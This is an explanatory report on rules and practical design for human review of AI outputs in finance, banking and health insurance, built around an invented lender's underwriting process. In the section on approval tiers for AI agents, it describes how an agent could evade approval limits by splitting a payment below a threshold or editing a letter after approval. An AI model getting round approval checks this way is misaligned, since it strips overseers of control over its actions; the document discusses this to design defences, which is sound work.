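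Until 2023, Rule 17a-4 required firms to store electronic records in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Firms can now use a time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, "if applicable", the individual who made it. The firm must also be able to re-create the original record. If a supervisor changes "approved" to "rejected", for example, the system must keep both entries. The words "if applicable" leave some doubt about how to record a change that an AI agent makes without human involvement.

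It is less clear whether a broker must keep its staff's prompts. A chatbot's answer to a customer is a communication from the firm. But McGuireWoods (2025) reports that the most common use FINRA observed was summarising and extracting information from large volumes of data. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a prospectus hasn't obviously communicated with anyone. The prompt and the summary might still count as internal business communications, especially if the analyst forwards the summary to a colleague.

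FINRA's 2026 oversight report covers this gap, but only with suggestions. FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and should not be read as requiring firms to adopt any particular practice beyond existing rules. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes the report's advice on prompt and output logs, model versions and human review as much more specific than the previous year's.

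A suggestion can still become a duty if a firm writes it into its own procedures. According to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025), FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use. If a broker's procedures say "we log all prompts" but the broker doesn't log them, an examiner can cite the binding requirement that firms enforce their procedures. A broker should therefore promise only the logging it can carry out.

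The report also covers AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks without a person directing each step. The consultancy iason lists the risks FINRA identified, including excessive autonomy, actions beyond the intended scope and steps that are hard to audit. FINRA advises firms to consider limiting agents' access, tracking their actions and setting guardrails. An agent that reads research, picks a bond and places an order might take 30 steps in a minute. The principal who reviews the trade would see only the last step unless the firm had recorded the others.

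### Banking

US banks have the least specific rules of the four industries. From 2011, their main reference on models was the supervisory letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the guidance as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

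SR 26-2 concerns the quality of models rather than individual decisions. It describes testing a model before use, monitoring it afterwards and keeping an inventory. It also describes "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model and have enough independence and standing to get it changed. This resembles meaningful review of a single output, but the experts judge the model as a whole. A bank could follow all of this without anyone looking at a particular loan application. The guidance doesn't set a retention period.

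The guidance is also weaker than many readers of SR 11-7 would expect. The agencies state that it isn't enforceable and that examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound practice.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers ordinary machine learning. If the invented lender were a US bank, the guidance would apply to its credit-scoring model but not to the language model that summarises payslips. But if the summary feeds into the score, its errors become errors in the credit-scoring model's inputs, and input quality is one of the risks the guidance covers.

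Banks' use of generative AI is still regulated despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. Banks must still operate safely and soundly and comply with consumer protection and fair lending law, whatever technology they use. The exclusion also makes less difference than it appears to, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

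For lending records, the most important binding rule is probably Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It must also keep the application, any written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application, and its written notice of the decision for 25 months after notifying the applicant. An AI summary that an underwriter relied on seems to count as such information, so the bank should keep it for the same period, even though SR 26-2 excludes the tool that produced it. Regulation B doesn't require a person to review the decision.

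The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request gathers comments but doesn't impose duties, so any new guidance or rule would have to come later.

Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of every size, with effort in proportion to risk. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning and, unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative systems. The payslip summariser would therefore probably belong in a Canadian lender's model inventory, with a risk rating, a named owner and a record of who reviewed and approved it.

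E-23 is also guidance, but OSFI supervises institutions against its guidelines, so Canadian banks have more reason to follow E-23 than US banks do to follow SR 26-2. Neither document requires a review record for each case. A lender that operates in both countries could use E-23 as its common standard for approving models, but it would still have to decide which outputs a person should check.

### Health insurance

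Health insurers often decide whether treatment is "medically necessary" before they agree to pay for it. Some US laws require a qualified person to make that decision, a requirement the banking rules don't have.

California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to the state's health plans and health insurers. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

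Suppose a doctor requests 20 sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer's software recommends ten. The insurer might record this as an approval, but it modifies the request, so a clinician has to decide. If the software recommends all 20, the ban doesn't apply and the insurer can approve the request automatically. UK data protection law has no such exception, because a favourable decision can also be significant.

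SB 1120 doesn't prescribe the fields of a review record, so an insurer has to work out from the duty what its file should show:

- the clinician's name, licence and relevant expertise
- the treating provider's request and the clinical notes that the clinician read
- the software's recommendation, if there was one
- the clinician's decision and the clinical reasons for it

Insurers must also include some of this in their letters. California law requires a denial to explain the reasons and the criteria used, and the notice to the treating provider must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The name alone is little evidence that the professional reviewed the case, and in lawsuits against large US insurers, patients allege that software effectively made such decisions.

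SB 1120 also requires insurers to describe their use and oversight of AI in their written policies, to review the tools periodically and to make them available for inspection. A state examiner could therefore compare the policy, the tool and a sample of patient files.

Other states word their rules differently, which affects what an insurer has to prove. Nebraska bars AI from being the "sole basis" for a denial, and an insurer might argue that any human sign-off satisfies this. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", which could be a problem for an insurer whose doctors rely heavily on an automated score. In Arizona, a medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An Arizona insurer would want the director's reasons on file, because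 a signature alone can't show that the director judged the case independently.

Many large US employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. But when one of these plans denies a claim, federal claims rules let the member ask for every document the plan considered or generated in making the decision, even those it did not rely on. An AI recommendation seems to qualify, so a plan that deletes its AI outputs could be unable to answer a lawful request.

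Federal rules also require private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, to have a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise review a case before they refuse care as medically unnecessary. The plans must keep their records for ten years.

### The rules side by side

The retention periods below are minimums. If more than one applies to a record, the firm should use the longest, unless data protection law requires it to delete personal data sooner.

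| Industry | Who must review | What record must exist | How long | Binding or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, US | The quality control unit; also a second person for master records and laboratory tests | Batch records, approvals and investigations; electronic signatures with name, time and meaning | 1 year after the batch expires | Binding, though the FDA doesn't strictly enforce all of Part 11 |
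| Medicines, EU | A Qualified Person certifies each batch | Batch documents with audit trails; under draft Annex 22, records of human review where the firm has tested the model less | 1 year after expiry or 5 years after certification, whichever is longer | The directive is binding through national law; Annex 11 is guidance; Annex 22 is a draft |
| Securities, US | A registered principal for trades and most mass messages; a designated reviewer for selected correspondence | Written evidence of review, with the reviewer's name and date for messages | 3 years for communications; 6 years for ledgers and daily trade records | Binding; FINRA's advice on prompt logs and model versions is not |
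| Banking, US | Nobody for individual decisions; objective experts for models | The application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice of the decision | 25 months for consumer credit; no period in SR 26-2 | Regulation B is binding; SR 26-2 is guidance and excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Banking and insurance, Canada | Reviewers and approvers of each model | A model inventory and supporting documents | No fixed period | Guidance from 1 May 2027, which includes AI |
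| Health insurance, California | A licensed physician or other competent health professional, for any denial, delay or modification based on medical necessity | The clinical reasons, the criteria and the name of the professional responsible | 5 years for managed care plans | Binding |
| Medicare Advantage, US | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise, before a medical-necessity denial | The decision and the records behind it | 10 years | Binding |

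## Turning a written oversight policy into a step in the work

Once a firm knows which outputs someone must check, it usually writes a policy. The invented lender's policy has one sentence on the subject: "An underwriter reviews every decline." To put that sentence into practice, the lender has to change its software, its staffing and what its underwriters are allowed to do.

### Design and operation

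Auditors ask two things about a control, meaning any procedure that should prevent or catch errors. Would it work if people followed it? And did they follow it? The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, treats these as separate tests of "design effectiveness" and "operating effectiveness". (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of US public companies.)

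The standard doesn't cover loan decisions, but the distinction is easy to apply to them. A system that sends letters regardless of what the underwriter enters is deficient in design, however well the underwriters do their reviews. If the system is designed to wait for the underwriter, but a fault on three days in May released 1,800 letters early, the design is sound but the operation is deficient. A control also fails in operation if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence, for example if an underwriter isn't allowed to approve a loan against the model's advice.

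An auditor can test a control's design largely from documents, interviews and a walk through the process, but testing its operation requires evidence from a period of time. For an opinion on a company's controls at year-end, that period may be shorter than a year. But an auditor who wants to rely on a control when checking the year's accounts needs evidence for the entire period of reliance. The lender's claim also requires evidence for the whole period it covers, because it says that an underwriter reviewed every decline, including the van buyer's in June. Even complete records from December would not be enough to support that claim.

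The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Applied to the lender, from weakest to strongest, an auditor could:

- ask the underwriters how they review declines
- watch them do it
- inspect the documents from past reviews
- repeat some reviews independently and compare the results

Asking is not enough on its own, and inspecting documents can also yield very little if they contain only a signature. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned auditors that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. The warning was about managers' reviews of financial figures, such as comparing revenue with the budget, but an underwriter's click on "uphold" has the same weakness.

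The lender also can't use a month without complaints as evidence that its oversight worked. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts can't infer that the controls worked. The lender might have received no complaints only because the model made few mistakes, or because applicants didn't notice them.

The analogy with accounting doesn't hold for occasional missed reviews. An auditor can call a control effective even if it sometimes fails, because the aim is reasonable assurance about the accounts as a whole. An auditor might therefore accept the lender's underwriters failing to review 1% of declines. But that is 120 applicants a month, and under UK data protection law each of them would have received a decision with no human involvement.

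### From one sentence to a working step

The sentence "an underwriter reviews every decline" leaves at least eight questions open, and the lender has to settle each of them before the review can work.

| Part | What the sentence leaves open | What the lender could set up |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What counts as a decline | The case system opens a review task whenever the model recommends refusing a loan |
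| Hold on release | Whether the letter waits | The letter system sends nothing without the number of an underwriter's decision |
| Named role | Which underwriters | A list of people with lending authority and training on the model |
| Information shown | What they look at | The application, payslips and credit report, beside the model's recommendation and reasons |
| Power to refuse | What they may do | Approve the loan, change the reasons or ask for more documents, without a manager's consent |
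| Time allowed | How long they have | Enough staff for six minutes a case on average, with no penalty for taking longer |
| Escalation | Who takes difficult or late cases | A senior underwriter, after a request for help or two working days in the queue |
| Absence cover | Who reviews when people are away | Trained deputies from another team; if none is free, the letters wait |

The hold matters most, because without it the other seven parts are optional. It is also the easiest part to test. The lender can try to send a letter for a case with no decision, which should fail and leave a record of the failure in the log. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company properly controls changes to its IT systems.

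When a review is late, the case should move to another person, and the applicant can get a message that the decision is taking longer. If a manager worried about delays had the hold expire after 24 hours instead, letters would go out unreviewed on the days when the underwriters had fallen behind.

The information on the screen limits which errors a reviewer can catch. An underwriter who saw only the model's recommendation and its two reasons could not have discovered that the van buyer had spent four years with one employer. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing bodies, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI*, published in February 2026, makes a useful distinction using the example of an AI tool that matches accounting entries to supporting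 documents. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the matches using only the tool's output, but not if someone repeats the matching for all the items or a sample of them.

When a company relies on AI, COSO wants more evidence about the AI, including the prompt, settings and model version. This guidance is for controls over financial reporting, but the lender can require the same evidence for its own screen. If underwriters read a language model's summary of the payslips instead of the payslips themselves, they are checking one AI output against another.

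On paper, underwriters may have the power to overrule the model, but it can still be awkward to use. If upholding a decline takes one click and overturning it takes a 200-word memo, a tired underwriter will uphold more declines. The lender could ask for a short reason either way. It should also keep its underwriters out of the model's settings, because someone who could move the cut-off could shorten their own queue. COSO recommends separating the people who can configure an AI tool from those who review its outputs.

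Even a well-built step can send work to the wrong person. COSO describes an internal audit team whose AI tool assigned papers to reviewers according to their expertise. Someone had filled in the expertise field incorrectly, so the tool sent a control-testing project to a junior employee. The team then added a second check on the routing of high-risk papers.

Before launch, the lender can do what auditors call a walkthrough. The lender follows one application from the form to the letter, using the same screens and documents as the staff, and questions each person along the way. "What do you do if you disagree with the model?" is a good question because an underwriter who doesn't know the answer has never acted on a disagreement.

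### How many reviewers the policy needs

The time allowed is the only part of the step that anyone can check by simple arithmetic. If a proper review takes six minutes on average, the lender's 600 daily reviews take 60 hours. After breaks, meetings and training, an underwriter may have six productive hours in an eight-hour day, so the lender would need ten underwriters at work every day.

With only four underwriters, the lender has 24 hours of reviewing time, which allows 2.4 minutes per case regardless of the policy. An underwriter could read the recommendation in that time but would struggle to compare it with several months of payslips.

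| Underwriters at work | Hours available | Minutes per case if they finish all 600 | Cases left over each day at 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 48 | 4.8 | 120 |
| 4 | 24 | 2.4 | 360 |

The last two columns show the two ways a shortage can play out. If the four underwriters stick to six minutes and the hold works, the backlog reaches 7,200 cases after a 20-day month. That is bad for applicants, but management could not miss it. If the underwriters speed up instead, the queue is empty every evening and management sees no sign of a problem. COSO suggests tracking the size of review queues and how quickly staff clear them. A lender that tracks both should be suspicious when four people clear a queue that used to require ten.

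To have ten underwriters at work each day, the lender needs to employ twelve if each is away one day in eight for holidays, illness or training. The number also depends on which decisions trigger a review. Adding offers of less than the applicant asked for, at 100 a day, would mean ten more hours of work a day and roughly two more underwriters.

A six-minute average doesn't show how long the difficult cases take. If one decline in five needs 15 minutes, those 120 cases use half the day's review time and leave 3.75 minutes for each of the others. That may be plenty for an obvious decline. If it isn't, the lender has set the average too low.

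A fault in the model can also upset this calculation. COSO describes a company whose AI tool reconciled sales and purchases between its subsidiaries. A misconfigured currency setting caused the tool to send a batch of matches to people as exceptions, and the company closed its monthly accounts two days late. A similar fault at the lender might raise the daily declines from 600 to 900. If the ten underwriters tried to keep up, they would have four minutes per case and would give each output less attention when the outputs were less reliable. The lender therefore needs to set a number of daily declines above which it stops the model instead of hurrying the underwriters.

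Firms are also under pressure to employ fewer reviewers. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversee work they have handed to AI, while bank executives promote AI as a way to reduce their workforces. If a lender decides it can afford only four underwriters, it has to review fewer cases and say so in its policy.

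### Choosing what to review

COSO recommends human review in proportion to the risk, from repeating all of the AI's work to sampling the exceptions. In practice, a firm can choose from four main patterns, and most firms that use AI for more than one purpose will need several.

| Pattern | How it works | Evidence it leaves | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | A person decides each case before release | A decision for every case | Serious decisions in manageable numbers, or where the law requires a person each time |
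| Review by risk tier | Software releases the low-risk outputs, and a person decides the rest | The rule, the tier of each case and a decision for each reviewed one | Large volumes in which software can pick out the risky cases |
| Sampling after use | A person checks a random selection after release | The sampling method, the errors found and the corrections | Outputs that do little harm or that the firm can reverse |
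| Monitoring with power to stop | A person watches totals and alerts and can halt the system | The limits, the alerts, the response to each and tests of the stop | Fast systems whose individual actions are minor |

Sorting declines into tiers by risk would let the lender make better use of its four underwriters. They could spend ten minutes on each of the 120 riskiest declines, which takes 20 hours, instead of 2.4 minutes on each of the 600. The remaining four hours would cover a random sample of 24 from the other 480. However, software alone would decide those 480, so the lender would have to offer the applicants the UK safeguards for automated decisions.

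The review then depends on the rule that picks the 120. In one of COSO's examples, an AI tool records a transaction without review only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the transaction breaks no policy. All other transactions go to a person, with enough context to judge them. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample afterwards. These precautions are worthwhile because a manager who lowers the required confidence from 95% to 90% during a busy week may remove hundreds of cases from review without changing the written policy.

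Confidence scores are a poor guide by themselves, since a model can give a wrong answer a high score. COSO describes a legal team whose AI tool found termination clauses accurately in clean PDFs but much less accurately in scanned faxes. The team began sorting documents by type and sending low-confidence faxes to people. The lender could likewise separate out payslips that applicants photograph on their phones and send them all to an underwriter, whatever their confidence scores.

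Sampling after use lets the lender estimate how often the model makes mistakes, but it does little for the people affected. Suppose 2% of the 9,600 unreviewed letters in a month, or 192 letters, give a false reason. A sample of 24 a day, or 480 a month, would find about ten of them. The lender could correct those ten, but it would reach the other 180 or so applicants only if it worked out what had caused the errors and searched for similar cases. It would also need to look at the whole month's results, because most daily samples would contain no errors.

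Some failures never reach a reviewer under any of the first three patterns. In another COSO example, an accounting tool estimated expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the tool stopped recording the monthly expense, so there was no output to review. The accountants noticed the missing entry only when they compared the month's totals with what they expected. Similarly, if the lender lost an application before the model scored it, someone would find the gap by comparing the number of applications with the number of decisions.

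*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this need for several kinds of checking in its framework. It separates real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI performs over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report while a system designer watches for a gradual loss of accuracy. The underwriter provides real-time oversight, as the radiologist does, and the drug maker that grouped its risk ratings by site was providing systemic oversight.

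### Approval tiers for AI agents

Reviewing every output becomes impractical when the AI is an agent that takes many actions for each case. Suppose the lender replaces its model with an agent that fetches credit reports, emails applicants for missing documents, updates their files and drafts the letters. With 600 applications a day and 20 actions for each, the agent takes 12,000 actions a day. Even at a minute each, approving them would take 200 hours, or 34 full-time reviewers, most of whom would spend the day approving routine actions such as opening a file.

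The usual approach is to sort actions by the harm they could do. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers of this kind for agents that defend financial firms against cyberattacks. An action goes to a person if its impact is high, the agent's confidence in it is low, or it is irreversible. Refreshing the agent's threat data is in the lowest tier. In the paper's example, the agent finds an email that probably impersonates a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent recommends holding the payment and drafting a report to the regulator. Both steps are reversible, but the agent's confidence is only 0.71, so the case goes to a person under the middle tier.

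Fatouros and colleagues also require review before the agent stores anything in its memory that could affect its later reasoning. If the lender's agent remembers that "payslips from this employer are unreliable", that one note could affect hundreds of later applicants. This review is easy to overlook because saving a note seems harmless. The researchers have not tested the design in live use, so it shows how a firm could arrange the tiers but not how well the tiers work.

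The lender's own tiers might look like this:

- The agent may read documents and fetch credit reports freely, and the system logs each action.
- It may ask applicants for missing documents, and a person checks a sample of the messages.
- It must wait for approval before it changes an applicant's recorded income, sends a refusal or pays out a loan.
- It may never change its own permissions or the rules for the tiers.

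An agent can get around these limits unintentionally. If payments under £1,000 need no approval, an agent that splits a £9,000 loan into ten payments of £900 will never need approval. The rule therefore has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. Each approval also has to cover one exact action. If an underwriter approves a draft letter and the agent then edits the wording to improve it, the applicant gets a letter that nobody approved. The system can prevent this by cancelling the approval whenever the content changes.

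As evidence, the lender needs the log of every action, the tier that applied, the version of the rules in force and the approvals. COSO also recommends simulating changes to an agent's routing before they go live and recording the expected route, so that someone can spot departures from it.

Someone must still be able to stop the actions that go ahead without approval. At 30 actions a minute, an agent would take 150 more while a supervisor spent five minutes reading an alert and deciding what to do. So the software should pause the agent automatically when it crosses a limit, such as 50 emails in ten minutes, and let the supervisor decide whether to restart it. The lender should practise stopping the agent and keep the results, because otherwise it won't know how many more actions the agent would complete before it stopped.

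### Doubts about relying on human review

Financial regulators have begun to question how much a human reviewer can do. In February, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England the model was failing as AI use grew. Those firms would save money if regulators expected fewer reviews, so their claim is weak evidence on its own. But in May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

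Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference in June that relying on a human in the loop for all of AI agents' actions "is unlikely to be realistic" (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The problem is likely to grow as agents take on longer tasks, which involve more actions between human checks. In the same speech, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden noted that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024.

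The Bank has also shown interest in ways to stop AI systems quickly. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) covered the idea in July. In September, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for one. A kill switch suits a market in which many systems might fail together within minutes, but on an otherwise normal day it would not have caught the one false reason in the van buyer's case.

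These arguments still leave room for human review. The FSB's draft list of 12 sound practices for AI in finance, published in June, includes human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Breeden's argument is about volume, so it is much stronger for 12,000 agent actions a day than for 600 loan refusals. The argument for overall accountability is also partly about staffing, because an executive who answers for the whole lending process, unlike an underwriter with 2.4 minutes per case, can hire six more underwriters.

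The best-known academic critique is a 2022 paper by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They accept bad outputs and override good ones, and explanations of the output don't reliably help. The policies can then do harm, because promising human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use, and the reviewer gets blamed when the system fails. Green proposed that a government agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it.

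Gaube and colleagues agree that reviewers can miss errors and add new ones, and they cite Green's point that effective oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. They also warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real means to do it. But they see many of these failures as design problems. They propose a framework in which trained people have explicit duties, enough time and the power to intervene, and they judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They concede that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight, so the framework describes how to build oversight but doesn't show that it works.

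Another reply is that Green's standard should also apply to the alternatives. If the lender drops the review, it needs evidence that applicants will catch the errors themselves, which is doubtful if many just apply elsewhere. Some firms also have no choice. A California health insurer, for example, can't replace its clinicians with a kill switch, even if it doubts they pay attention.

Green's argument is very persuasive against the lender's original sentence, which promised a review when the lender allowed only 2.4 minutes for it. The argument is weaker against a lender that makes 12,000 similar decisions a month and can therefore measure whether its underwriters catch mistakes. If they miss most mistakes even with six minutes and the right documents, hiring more underwriters won't help, and the lender should fix the model or stop using it for refusals.

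## What to record about each review

A lender that wants to measure whether its underwriters catch mistakes needs to record more than a click for each review. The table below is a full record of the van buyer's case, which underwriter J. Smith reviewed on 16 June.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 20417 |
| Review | 20417-R1 |
| Output reviewed | 20417-A, created at 9:03 |
| Inputs | Application form and credit report, as stored at 9:02 |
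| Model and settings | Credit model 4.2, cut-offs version 7 |
| Output shown | "Decline. 1: card balances near their limits. 2: short time in current job." |
| Other material | Payslips, opened at 10:41; credit report, opened at 10:44 |
| Reviewer | J. Smith, underwriter, staff number 118 |
| Authority | May approve loans of up to £25,000 against the model's recommendation; trained on model 4.2 in May |
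| Opened | 10:40 |
| Decided | 10:49 |
| Decision | Decline upheld, reasons changed |
| Edits | Reason 2 deleted |
| Reason | "Payslips give a start date of May 2022 with the same employer, so the second reason is wrong. Card balances are at 94% of their limits, which is enough to decline under lending rule 12." |
| Final action | Letter 20417-L1, sent at 11:30 under review 20417-R1, giving reason 1 only |

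Smith chose the decision and the edit on screen and typed the two sentences of the reason. The software filled in everything else.

### What each field is for

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) offers a test for deciding which fields to record. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, repeat it (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. The record must also be accurate. A field belongs in the record if leaving it out would prevent a reader from doing one of these four things.

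The case number alone doesn't identify what the reviewer checked, because one application can produce several AI outputs, such as a recommendation, a summary of the payslips and a draft letter. Each output needs its own number. The record should also include a fixed copy of the inputs, because a credit report fetched in December will differ from the one the model used in June.

If a language model produced the output, the lender also needs to record the prompt version. A manager who adds "treat jobs of under two years as unstable" to the instructions can change hundreds of recommendations while the model stays the same. Ojewale and colleagues recommend giving version numbers to prompts, the document indexes a model searches and its safety settings, and recording who changed them and when.

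The record should hold the output as it appeared on Smith's screen. If the screen hides the second reason behind a "more" button, the lender could store a reason that Smith never saw. The record should also distinguish the documents Smith opened from those that were available. The 10:41 entry for the payslips matters most because Smith's correction depended on them.

The lender should copy Smith's authority into the record instead of looking it up later. If Smith has moved to another team by December, the staff directory would show permissions that Smith didn't have in June.

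The opening and decision times show the order of events, but the lender also needs to know when Smith wrote the reason. Brandes argues that the person who decides should make the record at the time, because a later reader can't tell an accurate late explanation from a rationalisation. US courts apply a similar rule to government agencies, which may later elaborate on the reason they gave for a decision but may not supply a new one. That rule doesn't bind a private lender, but an examiner will probably distrust a reason written after a complaint. Smith should be able to add a dated note without changing the original entry. Brandes also proposes an automatic check that flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision.

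The decision field works best with a few fixed options, such as "decline upheld", "decline upheld, reasons changed", "loan approved" and "documents requested". The lender also needs the text from before and after any edits. In a hospital scenario that Ojewale and colleagues describe, investigators want to know how often clinicians accepted an AI's draft notes with few changes, which a hospital could not work out if it had kept only the finished notes.

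It also helps to mark where each piece of text came from. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, separates fields an AI filled in, fields a person entered and fields someone checked against the source. The lender could mark its case files in the same way, so that a later reader doesn't mistake an income figure the AI took from a payslip for one Smith had checked. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) similarly links each passage in a formal safety or compliance argument to the model version that drafted it and the person who approved or changed it.

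Smith's reason has to explain both the deletion and the refusal. The first sentence explains the deletion. Without the second, an examiner would see that Smith had found one of the model's two reasons to be false and refused the loan anyway, but not why.

Brandes would add a field to the lender's list for what the decision does not establish. Smith decided only that this application failed one lending rule on one day. If the lender's insurance arm later finds "declined" on the file and treats the van buyer as a bad risk in general, it is concluding more than Smith decided. The field could hold a standard sentence, since the limits are the same for most declines.

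### Linking the output, the review and the letter

The fields are useful only if they concern the same output and the same letter. The lender can make the link in four steps:

1. When the model produces its recommendation, the system stores it as 20417-A and locks it.
2. The review screen loads that stored copy instead of asking the model again, and the software writes "20417-A" into Smith's review record.
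3. The letter system asks for a review number. It checks that 20417-R1 belongs to this case and allows a refusal, then builds the letter from the reasons Smith kept.
4. When it sends the letter, it stores a copy with the number 20417-R1.

An examiner can start from the letter and follow the numbers back to the application. Each entry points to an earlier one because Smith's record, saved at 10:49, could not include a letter sent at 11:30. Adding it later would mean altering a finished record. The last row of the table therefore comes from the letter system's entry, which the case screen displays beside Smith's.

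The link between an output and its inputs should be recorded with the same care. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for storing evidence about AI-assisted work, calls this link a particularly weak point in current AI audits. A log might show that the model ran at 9:03 and that the lender held three credit reports on the applicant, but not which of them the model read.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) illustrates the linking method with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends an email. For one email, three separately written logs agree. The approval server recorded that a person approved the address and the exact file at 10:02:11. The agent's log contains a reference to that approval, and the mail gateway recorded delivery of the same file to the same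 address four seconds after the approval.

For a second email, the agent's chat window recorded that the user had confirmed sending it, but the approval server had no approval for that address and file. Zhao counts this as a policy breach if the server's log is complete. The confirmation shows only that the chat window registered a click under someone's account. Smith's click on "uphold" would be equally weak evidence if the letter system never checked for it.

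The agent's entry for a third email lacks the number that would link it to an approval, and the server's log for that hour has been lost. Zhao leaves the case undecided instead of assuming a breach. If the lender finds a letter with no review number and has also lost the log that might show why, it should likewise leave the case undecided and report the lost log as a separate failure.

### How the link breaks

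Regenerating an output breaks the link to its review if the new version replaces the old one under the same number. Suppose Smith asks a language model to summarise the payslips. The first summary gives a start date of May 2022, and the second, after Smith presses "regenerate", mentions a recent change of job. If the record says only "payslip summary reviewed", nobody can tell which one Smith relied on. The lender should give each version its own number and keep them all. Otherwise, a reviewer could regenerate the summary until it matched their own view and leave no trace of the earlier versions.

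The system can't track text that staff copy into email. If Smith pastes the refusal into a message to a colleague, who shortens it and sends it to the applicant, the email has no review number and the lender's only copy of the final wording is in the colleague's mailbox. The easiest remedy is to let only the letter system send refusals. If staff sometimes have to use email, the lender can require the review number in the message and save the sent version to the case.

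Editing outside the system can undo a reviewer's correction even when all the numbers match. Suppose someone downloads the approved letter to fix its layout, pastes in a standard paragraph that gives both of the model's reasons, and uploads it again as 20417-L1. An examiner could follow every link without finding a gap, but the van buyer would receive the false statement Smith had deleted.

The lender can prevent this by comparing the text it is about to send with the text that Smith approved. Software can do this by computing a hash of each text, a short code that changes if the text does. If the hashes differ, the letter should go back for another review. That review should be quick when the only change is a corrected phone number, or staff will look for ways to avoid it.

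### "Approved, J. Smith"

Now suppose that the lender had stored only the words "approved, J. Smith". Smith might have done exactly the same nine minutes of work, but an examiner could not answer any of these questions:

- Which application did Smith review, and which output?
- Did Smith approve the loan, or the model's advice to refuse it?
- Which version of the model gave the advice, and from what data?
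- What did the advice say?
- Did Smith open the payslips?
- Which J. Smith was it, and did they have the authority to overrule the model?
- Did the review come before the letter?
- Did Smith change anything, and why?
- Did the letter match the decision?

*Brain API* (2026), which proposes a control system for AI agents, compares its own decision records with the log of a checker that admits or rejects one request at a time. The paper lists six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards. An auditor could answer all six from the full record but only two from the log. The system's designers chose the questions, so the comparison favors their system, but the log does at least show what the checker admitted.

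The lender might respond by making every field compulsory. This catches missing fields but not empty or meaningless ones. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had defects such as an empty answer or a date that made no sense. Brandes designed the defects, so the results don't show how common such faults are in real records.

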